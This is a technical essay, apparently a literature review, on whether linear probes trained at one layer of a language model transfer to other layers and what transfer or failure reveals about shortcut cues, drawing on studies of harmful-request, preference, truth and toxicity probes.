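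Solving the formula for d′ gives d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Dividing the transferred d′ by the test layer's native d′ then gives the share of the available separation that the old probe still captures. Tsatsos uses this measure for transfer between models. It corrects for AUROC bunching up near 1. A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.95 is a 29 percent loss of separation, while a drop from 0.80 to 0.76 is a 16 percent loss.

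*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a geometric version of this for probes that distinguish squares from circles. A probe trained on red shapes works on blue ones to the extent that the difference between the average square and the average circle points in the same direction for both colours. If the two differences are perpendicular, the probe fails, and if they point in opposite directions, it ranks the shapes backwards. The same reasoning applies to layers, so transfer can fail because the direction that represents a property rotates between layers.

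### Temporal generalization in brain research

Neuroscientists have already used this design, with moments in time instead of layers. King and Dehaene (2014) call it the temporal generalization method in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. Researchers train a classifier to tell two kinds of stimulus apart from electrical or magnetic brain recordings at one moment, then test it at every other moment.

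King and Dehaene simulated several kinds of brain process to show what the off-diagonal scores add. One region that stays active, a chain of regions that become active in turn, and a region that becomes active twice all produced the same native scores but clearly different matrices. Sustained activity gave a square block of high scores, because a classifier trained at any moment worked at all the others. The chain gave high scores only near the diagonal. In a real experiment, classifiers could detect an unexpected sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each one worked only briefly, which suggests a series of different activity patterns.

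Decoding can also work well at two different times without transferring between them. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, classifiers for viewed objects did best at around 120 and 200 milliseconds but did not transfer between the two peaks. Classifiers from the first peak did transfer partly to a period after 350 milliseconds, so a pattern can apparently return after an interval.

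The comparison with brains is limited because the residual stream carries earlier content forward, so neighbouring layers should show some transfer whatever the probe relies on. A length cue can produce a square block of high transfer as easily as a representation of harm can.

### Choices that affect the scores

King and Dehaene recommend AUROC over accuracy for off-diagonal scores, because a transferred classifier may put every example in the same class. A constant shift in the classifier's outputs alone can cause this, but it doesn't change AUROC.

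Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the right threshold moved when they applied their Sudoku probes at different points in the solving process instead of at different layers. As the grid filled up, the share of digits for which the middle-layer probes got all 27 rows, columns and boxes right fell towards zero, but the probes' AUROC stayed at 1.0. Kniazev and Fijalkow also scored their layer-by-layer matrix by exact matches, so a shifted threshold may explain part of the early probes' failure there.

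A similar caution applies to Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, who took King and Dehaene's design to a Greek language model. Greek allows both subject-first and verb-first clauses with the same meaning. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 to tell them apart labelled 99.3 percent of verb-first sentences as subject-first when tested on early layers. Zacharopoulos and colleagues see this as a sign that late layers recode sentences towards the standard order. But the probe also labelled 98.0 percent of the subject-first sentences as subject-first, and a constant shift in the scores would produce much the same result. Their better evidence is an AUROC significantly below 0.5, since no constant shift can reverse a ranking. (Their probes received four summary statistics of the activations rather than the activations themselves,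 so the residual-stream argument doesn't carry over directly.)

Many researchers standardize activations before training a probe, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this separately at each layer, because the spread of the coordinates can differ substantially between layers. Standardizing doesn't change whether a linear probe can separate two classes if the researcher trains the probe on the standardized activations. But a frozen probe isn't retrained at the test layer, so the researcher must choose whether to keep the training layer's means and standard deviations or recompute them at the test layer.

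Recomputing the means shifts every score by the same amount, which can restore accuracy but doesn't change AUROC. Recomputing the standard deviations changes the probe's direction, because its effective weight on coordinate i is w_i/σ_i. Keeping the old σ_i, as Tsatsos did between models, tests whether the same direction in the residual stream still works, and it matches the derivation. The researcher can also report the rescaled version, but she should label the two clearly.

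The token position has to stay the same across layers, or the matrix will mix the effects of depth and position. The position also affects which cues can persist. A vocabulary cue can persist from the first layer to the last in an average over a request's tokens. The marker that closes the user's turn starts out identical in every request, so any information there that distinguishes requests must have come from other tokens through attention, even at layer 2.

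The type of probe can also affect transfer. A mean-difference probe uses w = μ₁ − μ₀, the average activation of the harmful requests minus that of the harmless ones. A logistic probe also accounts for how activations vary within each class. Very roughly, its w is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, so it gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little. This can raise the native score, because even a small difference between classes is easy to detect in such a direction. But it makes transfer riskier, because a little new variation in that direction can obscure the difference.

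Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, measured this trade-off for transfer between models. They carried probes from one model to another with a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences, and varied the probes in small steps from almost full covariance correction to plain mean difference. Across 12 ordered pairs of models, transferred AUROC rose steadily on all four main tasks as the probes approached plain mean difference. It rose from 0.60 to 0.82 for truthfulness and from 0.87 to 0.97 for harmful requests in XSTest. For truthfulness, the last step lowered the score on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 and slightly raised the transferred score.

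A researcher who tunes regularization for the best native score will tend to choose too weak a penalty for transfer. Logistic probes tuned this way scored 0.91 on XSTest, against 0.97 for mean difference. They did better on one test of prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a prompt), scoring 0.84 against 0.78.

This evidence comes from transfer between models, where an imperfect map causes some of the loss. Layers of one model need no map, so mean difference could have a smaller advantage there. One of Alpman and Altun's checks used a single model and layer. They trained pairs of probes on separate halves of the same data and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Mean-difference probes from the two halves had similarities of 0.78 to 0.97. Probes that kept most of the covariance correction had similarities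 below 0.2. Two such probes from different layers could therefore look nearly perpendicular even if the network represented the property identically at both layers.

Mean-difference probes are steadier, but they are no less likely to pick up shortcuts. If harmful requests are longer than harmless ones, the difference between the class averages includes the whole effect of length. Both kinds of probe take little compute to train, so it makes sense to fill in the matrix once with each.

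### Preference probes in Gemma-3-27B

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) computed a transfer matrix for how much a model prefers one task to another, a property that seems far removed from surface features. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and let it choose which to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, with higher values for tasks the model picked more readily. The tasks included competition mathematics, ordinary chatbot requests and harmful requests.

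Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the marker that closes the user's turn. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for choosing the penalty on large weights and 1,000 for testing. Because a utility is a number rather than a class, they scored the probe by the correlation r between predicted and measured utilities. Like AUROC, r stays the same if a constant is added to every prediction.

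The main probe, at layer 32 of 62, reached an r of 0.87. In a separate sweep of 20 layers, the probe at layer 2 already reached about 0.6. The score then climbed smoothly, peaked at about 0.83 around layers 29 to 32, and declined slowly. The square of r is the share of variance explained, so the layer-2 probe explained about 36 percent of the variance, roughly half of the 70 or so percent explained by the best probe in the sweep.

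Despite the smooth climb, the transfer matrix is inconsistent with a single signal that strengthens with depth. Layers 29 to 59 formed a block in which a probe from any layer predicted utilities almost as well at the others. Layers 2 to 17 formed a second, looser group, and probes transferred poorly between the two groups in both directions. The weight vectors showed the same split. Those in the late block had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another and were nearly perpendicular to those from the early layers.

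Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference direction is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. That is reasonable for the later layers, but the stable region starts at about layer 26 and covers only a little over half of the network. The transfer scores also deserve more weight than the cosines, because a probe can transfer well even when its cosine is low. In Alpman and Altun's tests on mathematics problems, transferred probes kept about 95 percent of their above-chance AUROC even though their cosine with the target model's own probe was only about 0.13.

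### Testing the late probe for topic

A probe could predict many of these utilities from topic alone, since harmful requests had some of the lowest utilities. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the one left out. The correlation fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. They also trained a probe on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that plays no part in Gemma's choices. The Gemma probe predicted the utilities better, by a wider margin on left-out topics.

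Next they changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, supplied a response that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of the response. Without a persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When they prompted Gemma to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher. For the text-encoder probe, the difference went from −3.23 to −1.01, shrinking by about two thirds without changing sign.

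The change of sign is much better evidence than a shrinking gap, because a reversal requires the network to combine the persona with the request. In a word-count classifier that averages over tokens, the extra text of the persona prompt alone would shrink the gap, but it could not reverse it, for the same reason that such a classifier fails on Leung's negation task.

However, the clean flip occurred only on Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's turn on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed but did not cross zero. The text encoder's ranking of true and false statements also reversed under an instruction to lie, so a persona flip does not prove that a probe detects the model's own preferences.

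A finer test gave similar results on both models. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence character description and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by some subject. They compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task on that subject ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions named the subject, so a probe that detected only a match between description and task would have had little basis for scoring the two versions differently.

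### Steering and the late block

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction by adding the probe's vector to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, changing the vector's scale from −6 to +6 percent of the average activation's length raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

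The same method hardly worked on Qwen. Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's at the layers compared (0.95 against 0.87), but steering shifted the choice by only 0.06, against 0.94 on Gemma. Much larger pushes did not help. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen routes each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken steering along a single direction. Still, the probe clearly predicted well along a direction with little demonstrated influence on the output.

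Even on Gemma, steering worked best outside the block where the probes transferred best. It was effective from about layer 17 to layer 26, mostly between the early and late blocks, and had little effect above layer 35. Gilg and colleagues also replaced the end-of-turn activation with the one from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34 and almost none at layer 35. Probes continued to predict utilities well beyond layer 35, so the upper part of the late block seems to hold information that the model has finished using at the end-of-turn token.

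### Readings of the early block

Gilg and colleagues' persona tests on Gemma used probes from late layers, so they don't show what the layer-2 probe detects. That probe may be detecting vocabulary. The first attention layers can carry little more than information about individual words and short phrases to the end-of-turn marker. That information would be enough to distinguish a geometry problem from a request for help with a scam, and so to predict a good part of the utilities.

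In another experiment, they removed the probe's direction from the layer 32 activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The correlation on ordinary held-out tasks barely changed, but on left-out topics it collapsed after the first removal. The later probes had relied on cues that worked only within familiar topics. Such cues could easily produce an r of 0.6 at layer 2.

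The early layers might instead hold a rough version of the same valuation along a different direction. Or the early signal might persist unchanged while later layers add so much other variation along its direction that the transferred score falls. The choice of probe could also contribute to the divide, because Gilg and colleagues tried only one kind, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Unstable fitting is unlikely to explain the whole divide, though, because neighbouring late layers agree closely.

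The late probe could still rely on topic even if transfer is poor, since the network could re-encode topic along a new direction in the middle layers. The evidence against this comes from the left-out topics and the persona tests. The obvious next experiment is to run both tests on the layer-2 probe. If its correlation drops sharply on left-out topics and its scores never flip under the evil persona, vocabulary becomes the most likely explanation. A word-count classifier trained on the same utilities would show how much of the 0.6 correlation is achievable without a network.

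## What success and failure of transfer between layers can mean

Gemma's early preference probes transferred poorly to late layers, but this alone does not show that they relied on vocabulary. That conclusion assumes that an early probe that fails at later layers was relying on a surface cue, while one that still works there was relying on meaning. The assumption has some intuitive appeal because early activations are close to the word embeddings and later layers combine the words. A signal that disappears in later layers therefore looks like one that is no longer needed once the network represents what the text means.

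But which property a probe relies on is one question, and whether the network keeps that property on the same direction is another. A transferred score bears directly only on the direction. There are four possible combinations:

| | The probe works at the later layer | The probe fails at the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| **It relies on a surface cue** | The residual stream carries the cue upwards unchanged | Later layers erase the cue, bury it under other variation or move it to a new direction |
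| **It relies on meaning** | The network had already settled on a direction at the probe's own layer | The network moves the property to a new direction as it processes the text further |

The inference assumes that cues rarely persist and that meaning rarely moves. If that were true, transfer would still be a useful hint despite the exceptions. Bayes' rule gives the size of the hint:

odds of a cue after seeing transfer = odds before × P(transfer | cue) / P(transfer | meaning).

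Suppose transfer succeeds for 80 percent of probes that rely on surface cues and 60 percent of probes that rely on meaning. Successful transfer then multiplies the odds that a probe relies on cues by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and failed transfer multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. With these rates, failure would be evidence against reliance on cues, which is the reverse of the usual inference. The rates are invented, but nobody seems to have measured the real ones, so it isn't clear whether successful transfer should raise or lower the odds.

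### A toy network

Let m be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, with equal numbers of each, so that m is also the label. Let c be +1 for a long request and −1 for a short one, and let c agree with m in 90 percent of the requests in each class. The activations at layers 4 and 20 are

h_4 = m·u_4 + c·v

h_20 = m·u_20 + c·v,

where u_4, u_20 and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The network carries length along v throughout but moves harm from u_4 to u_20. Because layers can only add to the residual stream, moving harm takes two steps: some layer must write m·u_20, and some layer must write −m·u_4 to cancel the old copy. Length persists without any work at all.

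The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four probes with an offset of zero. A probe that gives every request the same score has an accuracy of 50%.

| Probe's weights | Layer 4, cue agrees in 90% | Layer 20, cue agrees in 90% | Layer 4, cue independent | Layer 20, cue independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v (length) | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| u_4 (harm at layer 4) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| u_20 (harm at layer 20) | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
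| 0.8·u_4 + 0.2·v (mostly harm) | 100 | 90 | 100 | 50 |

Someone who saw only the first two columns of scores and accepted the inference would trust the length probe, which scores 90 percent across sixteen layers, and dismiss the u_4 probe, which scores 100 percent at its own layer but 50 percent at layer 20. Making length independent of harm corrects both mistakes. The length probe drops to 50 percent at every layer, while each harm probe still scores 100 percent on its own layer. The correction comes from the native scores, since the u_4 probe's transferred score is 50 percent whether or not length is correlated with harm.

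The probe in the last row is the most realistic, because training usually mixes the directions. It gives harm four times as much weight as length and is always right at layer 4. At layer 20 the harm part of its score has vanished, so the small length part decides every case and produces an accuracy of 90 percent. Its good transferred score comes entirely from its worst component. (In a real network, unrelated variation along u_4 would probably drown out some of that small component.)

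### Surface information that persists

Word identity persists into much later layers of real networks than the inference assumes. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two text-embedding models. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the token at each position. Probe accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

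They also tested how strongly wording affects the similarity of whole texts. Each test item had an original sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reused most of its words but changed the meaning. A layer passed an item if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Later layers passed more often, but layers at every depth failed on some items. The two embedding models, which are trained explicitly to capture similarity of meaning, were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but still failed often when it changed a colour or swapped who did what to whom.

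Token identity was hardest to decode in the middle layers, where errors from shared wording were also most common. A fall in word decodability is therefore poor evidence that the representation now mainly encodes meaning. A vocabulary probe trained at layer 4 of a 32-layer model might fail at layer 16 but partly work again at layer 26, so testing only layer 16 would miss the recovery. Whether the probe recovers depends on whether later layers encode words in the same direction as layer 4. Rizwan and colleagues trained a new probe at each layer, so their decodability curve doesn't show whether this happens.

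The running sum in the residual stream seems to preserve word identity. Li and Subramani found that, in the middle layers, probes for word identity had an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream but only 0.2 to 0.4 on the output of the attention modules. Among English models, those with more than five billion parameters also kept more word identity in their deep layers than BERT and similar encoders did. A vocabulary cue therefore has a better chance of surviving in the large models that people now want to monitor.

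A shortcut also needs much less information than the identity of each word. Identifying a token means choosing among thousands of possibilities, but a harmful-request probe can do well by detecting whether the request contains any alarming words. A single direction is enough for that, and it could remain intact at layers where many individual words can no longer be decoded.

A toxicity probe seems to work this way. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced most of its signal to two first-layer features, one that responds to insults about people's intelligence and another that responds to strong expletives and slurs. The probe's margin was predictable from the first layer onwards and stayed stable through all later layers, even though the training data paired texts so that keywords would not give away the label. The paper contains no transfer matrix, but a signal like this should transfer very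 well. Slurs are real evidence of toxicity, but a probe that relies on them could wrongly flag a news report that quotes one.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image classifiers trained on skewed and on clean data and found that layers throughout the network contributed to shortcut learning. Shallow layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the features the network should have used. This is only indirect evidence about probes, because these networks learned the shortcuts during their own training, whereas a probe picks up its shortcut from the probe's data. Still, it doesn't support the idea that surface cues are found in early layers and meaning in later ones.

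### How far directions rotate

False alarms occur only if the direction representing a meaningful property changes between layers, and such changes appear to be common. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured them for 17 concepts, including deception, urgency and negation, in 29 language models. Each concept had about 250 sentence pairs, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. At every layer, Henry computed the concept's mean-difference direction and measured how far apart the two groups of sentences were relative to their spread.

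The separation rises and falls with depth. Henry divided each network into zones at the low points between peaks, with an average of 2.2 zones per concept, and compared the concept's direction at the first and last layers of each zone. The mean cosine between these two directions was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, across the 493 combinations of concept and model. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of combinations.

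Noise in estimating the directions can also lower a cosine. Henry checked this by splitting the sentence pairs in half and computing the direction from each half at the layer where the groups separated best. The two halves agreed with a mean cosine of 0.970 over seven models, so noise looks like a minor factor at that layer. Henry acknowledges that directions at the start of a zone are harder to estimate, so part of the gap between 0.970 and 0.285 may be noise. The 0.285 figure also depends on where the zones begin and end, since longer zones showed more rotation. Counting every zone equally gives 0.342. The exact figure is uncertain, but the conclusion would change only if most of the rotation were an artefact, which seems unlikely.

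Whether the rotating directions represent meaning is less certain. Human raters judged most of the sentence pairs valid for 14 of the 17 concepts, but valid pairs can still differ in wording, and the directions would include that difference. Formality, which depends heavily on word choice, was one of the two concepts that rotated least. This is consistent with wording keeping a steadier direction than meaning, but one concept is weak evidence.

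A simple calculation converts rotation into lost performance. Suppose the two classes at the later layer form round Gaussian clouds of equal size, and let θ be the angle between the old probe's weights and the line that joins the centres of the clouds. The probe registers only the part of that line that lies along its weights, so it keeps a share cos θ of the class separation d′. For a layer with a native AUROC of 0.95, the consequences are as follows:

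| Cosine | Share of separation kept | Transferred AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 0.92 |
| 0.285 | 28.5% | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

A rotation of 32 degrees (a cosine of 0.85) would hardly show in a transfer matrix, but the average rotation in Henry's zones would look like a serious failure of transfer, even if both layers represented the concept equally well.

Tsatsos compared this prediction with measured scores, although the transfer was between models at the same layer. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests in XSTest rotated by 30 to 35 degrees between four base models and the reasoning models distilled from them. Distilled here means trained on text written by a stronger model. The formula predicts that a base model's probe would keep 82 to 86 percent of the separation available in the distilled model. The probes kept 88 to 98 percent, and their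 AUROC changed by no more than 0.011. In instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, the direction rotated by 17 to 34 degrees and the probes' AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. The rotation angle did not predict how much a probe's performance rose or fell.

This is probably because real activation clouds are not round and part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probes' weights. Alpman and Altun's mathematics probes are a more extreme example of the same effect, since they transferred well despite a cosine of about 0.13.

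Tsatsos also tracked 38 other directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, to check whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far. Most had rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The direction for prompt length had rotated more than the safety direction in all four model families. So the direction for a surface property can rotate further than the direction for a more meaningful one, which is the opposite of what happens in the toy network.

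Directions for different properties may also rotate together from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions at different depths. A direction from one layer was usually close to perpendicular to its counterpart many layers away. The exception was RISK-PERSONA, whose directions still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 when they were 14 to 16 layers apart. But the similarities between different directions within a layer hardly changed with depth. If all the directions rotate together, one rotation per pair of layers might undo the change for every property.

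### Surface properties that fail to transfer

The remaining combination is a surface cue that doesn't transfer. The Greek sentences used by Zacharopoulos and colleagues provide a nearly pure surface cue, because they differ only in word order within a clause. Probes for word order trained between about layers 5 and 19 worked above chance on a wide range of other layers, while probes trained on the last layers transferred poorly. Around layer 22, most of the probes' coefficients changed sign. So, at least for probes on summary statistics, whether this surface property transfers depends on which two layers the researcher compares.

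Transfer failed more severely on a set of logic problems. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement followed from another. The model almost always said yes. They trained probes on the first fifth of the layers to predict whether the model's answer was right. The probes had an error rate of 0.75 percent on those layers and 86 percent on the last two fifths of the layers.

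A shifted threshold cannot explain an 86 percent error rate. The statement followed in about 70 percent of the problems, so the model was right on about 70 percent of them, and a probe that put every problem in the same class would be wrong at most about 70 percent of the time. The late activations must therefore have reversed the probe's ranking of many problems.

It is much less clear what the early probes had detected. The model gave nearly every problem the same answer, so it was right on some types of problem and wrong on others, and each type had its own template. In one type that it always got wrong, the second statement repeats a name, as in "Alice is married to Alice". A probe could therefore predict the model's success by recognizing templates. That seems more plausible than a judgement about logic in the first few layers of a small model, and it would make the template another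 surface cue that fails to transfer. But the template, the correct answer and the model's success all coincide in these data, so we can't tell from the transfer scores which of them the probes detected. Yuan and Vlachos suggest that late activations for the failed problems drift towards those for the successful ones, and add that a general change in the distribution of activations could contribute.

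### Mapping one layer onto another

If rotation causes false alarms, one repair is to undo it before applying the probe. The tools for this came from work on what a model would predict as the next word if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An early method, the logit lens, applied the model's final decoding step directly to an intermediate activation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this failed on several models, partly because layers represent the same features differently. Their tuned lens gives each layer its own affine map, a matrix plus an offset, trained so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one.

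They also computed a transfer matrix by applying each layer's map to the activations of other layers. In Pythia 12B, predictions got a little worse at nearby layers and more so at layers whose activations had a different covariance. The matrix was not symmetric. From about layer 5 onwards, a couple of coordinates had very large variance, and maps trained on layers with these outliers did worse on layers without them than the other way round. Such outliers could also create a boundary at layer 5 in a probe's transfer matrix, which a researcher might mistake for the point where the model starts to represent meaning.

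*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) connected layers more directly, by fitting a matrix that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier layer's. It computed the matrix by least squares from activations recorded at both layers on many texts.

Carrying a layer-4 probe to layer 20 takes a map in the reverse direction, which estimates what the layer-4 activation was from the layer-20 activation: h_4 ≈ M·h_20 + k. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

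w·h_4 + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_20 + (w·k + b),

so the carried probe has the weights Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this rule to move probes between models. Steering vectors need the forward map instead, because they are displacements of the activation and not ways of scoring it. If the map is a pure rotation, the two rules give the same vector.

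This repair helps with rotation, but it helps surface cues just as much. Least squares predicts each coordinate of h_4 separately, and the best linear prediction of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the best predictions. With centred activations and no penalty on large weights, Mᵀw is therefore the vector q that minimizes

E[(w·h_4 − q·h_20)²].

Mapping layer 20 to the old probe's layer and then applying the probe is thus equivalent to training a new linear regression at layer 20 to predict the old probe's scores. It succeeds whenever a linear function can recover those scores from layer 20, whether they came from harm or from length.

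In the toy network, the fitted map takes u_4 to u_20 and leaves v unchanged. With the map, the layer-4 harm probe's accuracy at layer 20 rises from 50 to 100 percent, which removes the false alarm. The length probe stays at 90 percent. If the network had also moved length to a new direction, the length probe would have failed without the map, and the map would have restored its accuracy. Success after mapping shows only that the old signal is still linearly readable. Failure is somewhat more informative than it was without the map, because a change of direction no longer explains it, but it could still mean that the network discarded meaning rather than a surface cue.

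The text used to fit the map can also introduce an error. Suppose layer 20 no longer represents harm but still represents length. If the researcher fits the map to her own requests, where length and harm agree 90 percent of the time, the best estimate of m from layer 20 is 0.8·c. The mapped harm probe will then classify about 90 percent of the requests correctly, even though the layer doesn't represent harm. She can reduce this risk by fitting the map on neutral text in which length and harm are unrelated.

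Alpman and Altun took that precaution when they moved probes between models, fitting their maps on sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. They also found that a more accurate map does not necessarily transfer a probe better. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), kernel methods and neural networks all reproduced the neutral activations more closely than a rotation did, even with 20,000 sentences, but the probes they transferred did worse across the four main tasks. These flexible maps had shrunk some directions much more than others, which turned the probes away from where they should have pointed. A rotation instead preserves lengths and angles among the directions it covers. Maps between layers of one model might have less of this problem, but a researcher who uses one should still try a rotation and report the unmapped scores next to the mapped ones.

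A high score after transfer is weak evidence that a probe detects more than vocabulary, as two benchmarks illustrate. On a test for prompt injection, the transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.99, but a TF-IDF classifier, which uses word frequencies and no activations, reached 0.996. On JBB-Behaviors, a set of harmful and harmless requests, the transferred probes reached 0.95 and TF-IDF 0.76. Transfer succeeded on both benchmarks, so only the comparison with TF-IDF gives a reason to think that the probe detected something beyond vocabulary on JBB-Behaviors. The same comparison leaves that question open for prompt injection.

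### Planted cues

A direct way to check a test for shortcuts is to plant a shortcut and see whether the test finds it. Singh (2026) planted two shortcuts in a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative (*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, ACL student research workshop). One was a pattern of capitalization, and the other was a speaker's name or label placed before the text. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on versions in which the cue matched the sentiment in up to 99 percent of examples.

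Singh trained one linear probe for sentiment and another for the cue at every layer, then computed the absolute cosine between their directions. A high value means the two probes rely on similar directions. With the 99 percent capitalization cue, the cosine in the deep layers was about 0.26 to 0.28 in Llama and 0.31 to 0.34 in Gemma. Llama's accuracy on reviews without the cue fell from 93.2 to 49.0 percent, and Gemma's from 91.8 to 60.2 percent.

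The speaker prefix did less damage. Probes could detect it almost perfectly, but its direction stayed nearly perpendicular to the sentiment direction, with a cosine of about 0.08 to 0.15, and both models still correctly classified 86 to 88 percent of the reviews without the cue. So a cue can be easy to decode from the activations without contaminating the label direction. Likewise, decoding length at layer 20 doesn't prove that the harm probe there uses length. The overlap grew most visibly in the later layers, which also fits poorly with the idea that shortcuts belong to early ones.

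The exact numbers need replication. Llama's accuracy under the 99 percent capitalization cue is 49.0 percent in one part of the paper and 69.6 percent in another. Singh also tried a training penalty that pushes the two directions apart. It improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four comparisons where it helped, which is odd for separate training runs.

Even if the results hold up, they come from a different test. Singh compared the directions of two probes at the same layer and did not test either probe on another layer. The fine-tuning data also contained the cues, so the models themselves learned to depend on them, as the image classifiers did.

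No published study seems to have planted a known cue in a probe's data and checked whether a transfer matrix reveals it. The experiment would take fairly little work. A researcher could take XSTest, whose safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, and add a harmless opening sentence to 90 percent of the unsafe requests and 10 percent of the safe ones. She would then compute separate transfer matrices for probes trained on the original requests, probes trained on the altered ones, and probes trained to detect the added sentence. If the matrix for the added sentence looked like the one for the original requests, the test would have failed. Repeating this with other cues, other properties and several models would provide the two transfer rates that Bayes' rule requires.

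Planted cues have exposed a shortcut through native scores alone, without transfer between layers. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) added textures to images of handwritten digits and trained probes to name the digit from ten fixed representations, including raw pixels and the activations of pretrained vision models. When the texture predicted the digit perfectly during training, the probes were right on 98.7 percent of new images in which texture and digit still matched. On images in which the texture belonged to a different digit, they were right only 0.5 percent of the time and named the texture's digit 97.5 percent of the time.

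## Testing each layer's probe where the surface cue and the meaning disagree

The texture experiment exposed a shortcut by changing the test images while keeping each probe on one representation. A researcher can do the same at every layer of a language model. She trains one probe per layer, as she would for a transfer matrix, but then tests each probe on its own layer with a conflict set, in which the suspected cue no longer agrees with the label. Because each probe is trained and tested on the same layer, a rotation between layers can't explain a drop in the score. A 32-layer model gives her 32 native scores and 32 conflict scores, which she can plot as two curves against depth.

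### Building a conflict set

The most general method is to collect examples of every combination of cue and label. For the harmful-request probe, this gives four groups: long harmful, long harmless, short harmful and short harmless. The training data consist mostly of long harmful and short harmless requests, so a test set of short harmful and long harmless requests reverses the correlation between length and harm. A test set with equal numbers from all four groups makes length independent of harm.

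Negation is convenient when the label is truth or sentiment, because adding "not" reverses the label and leaves almost every other word unchanged. When the cue is particular words, the researcher can write training and test sets that express the same property but share no content words, which removes the cue without reversing it. She can also select examples so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths.

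Any other change to the test set should affect both classes equally. If every test statement contains "not", the word shifts all the scores by about the same amount and hardly affects AUROC, but if only the false statements contain it, it becomes a new cue. Training a fresh probe on part of the conflict set at each layer and testing it on the rest helps explain why the old probe failed. If the fresh probe fails too, that layer may not represent the property linearly for these inputs, so the old probe's failure isn't evidence of a shortcut.

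### Reading an AUROC near 1, 0.5 or 0

The earlier model of an activation, h = m·u + c·v plus noise, with harm along u and length along v, shows which scores to expect. If m = c throughout the training data, a mean-difference probe has weights proportional to u + v. On ordinary test requests, the gap between the average scores of the two classes is proportional to

(u + v)·(u + v) = |u|² + |v|².

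On a test set that reverses the cue, c = −m, and the gap is proportional to

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The ranking therefore reverses once the cue moves the activation further than the meaning does. The table gives the AUROC for several cases, assuming Gaussian noise and a class separation d′ of 4 on ordinary requests.

| What moves the activation | Ordinary test set | Cue independent of label | Cue reversed |
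|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meaning twice as far as the cue | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Both equally far | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| The cue twice as far as meaning | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| The cue only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On a reversed set, an AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5. A probe can rank nearly every pair backwards only if it uses a strong signal that runs against the label. A score of 0.5 can mean either that the probe relies equally on cue and meaning or that neither signal is present in the new inputs. A set with an independent cue distinguishes these cases, because the AUROC would be 0.84 if the probe relies equally on both signals and 0.50 if neither is present. With all four groups of requests, the researcher can compute the AUROC on both sets from the same data.

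### Truth probes and negated statements

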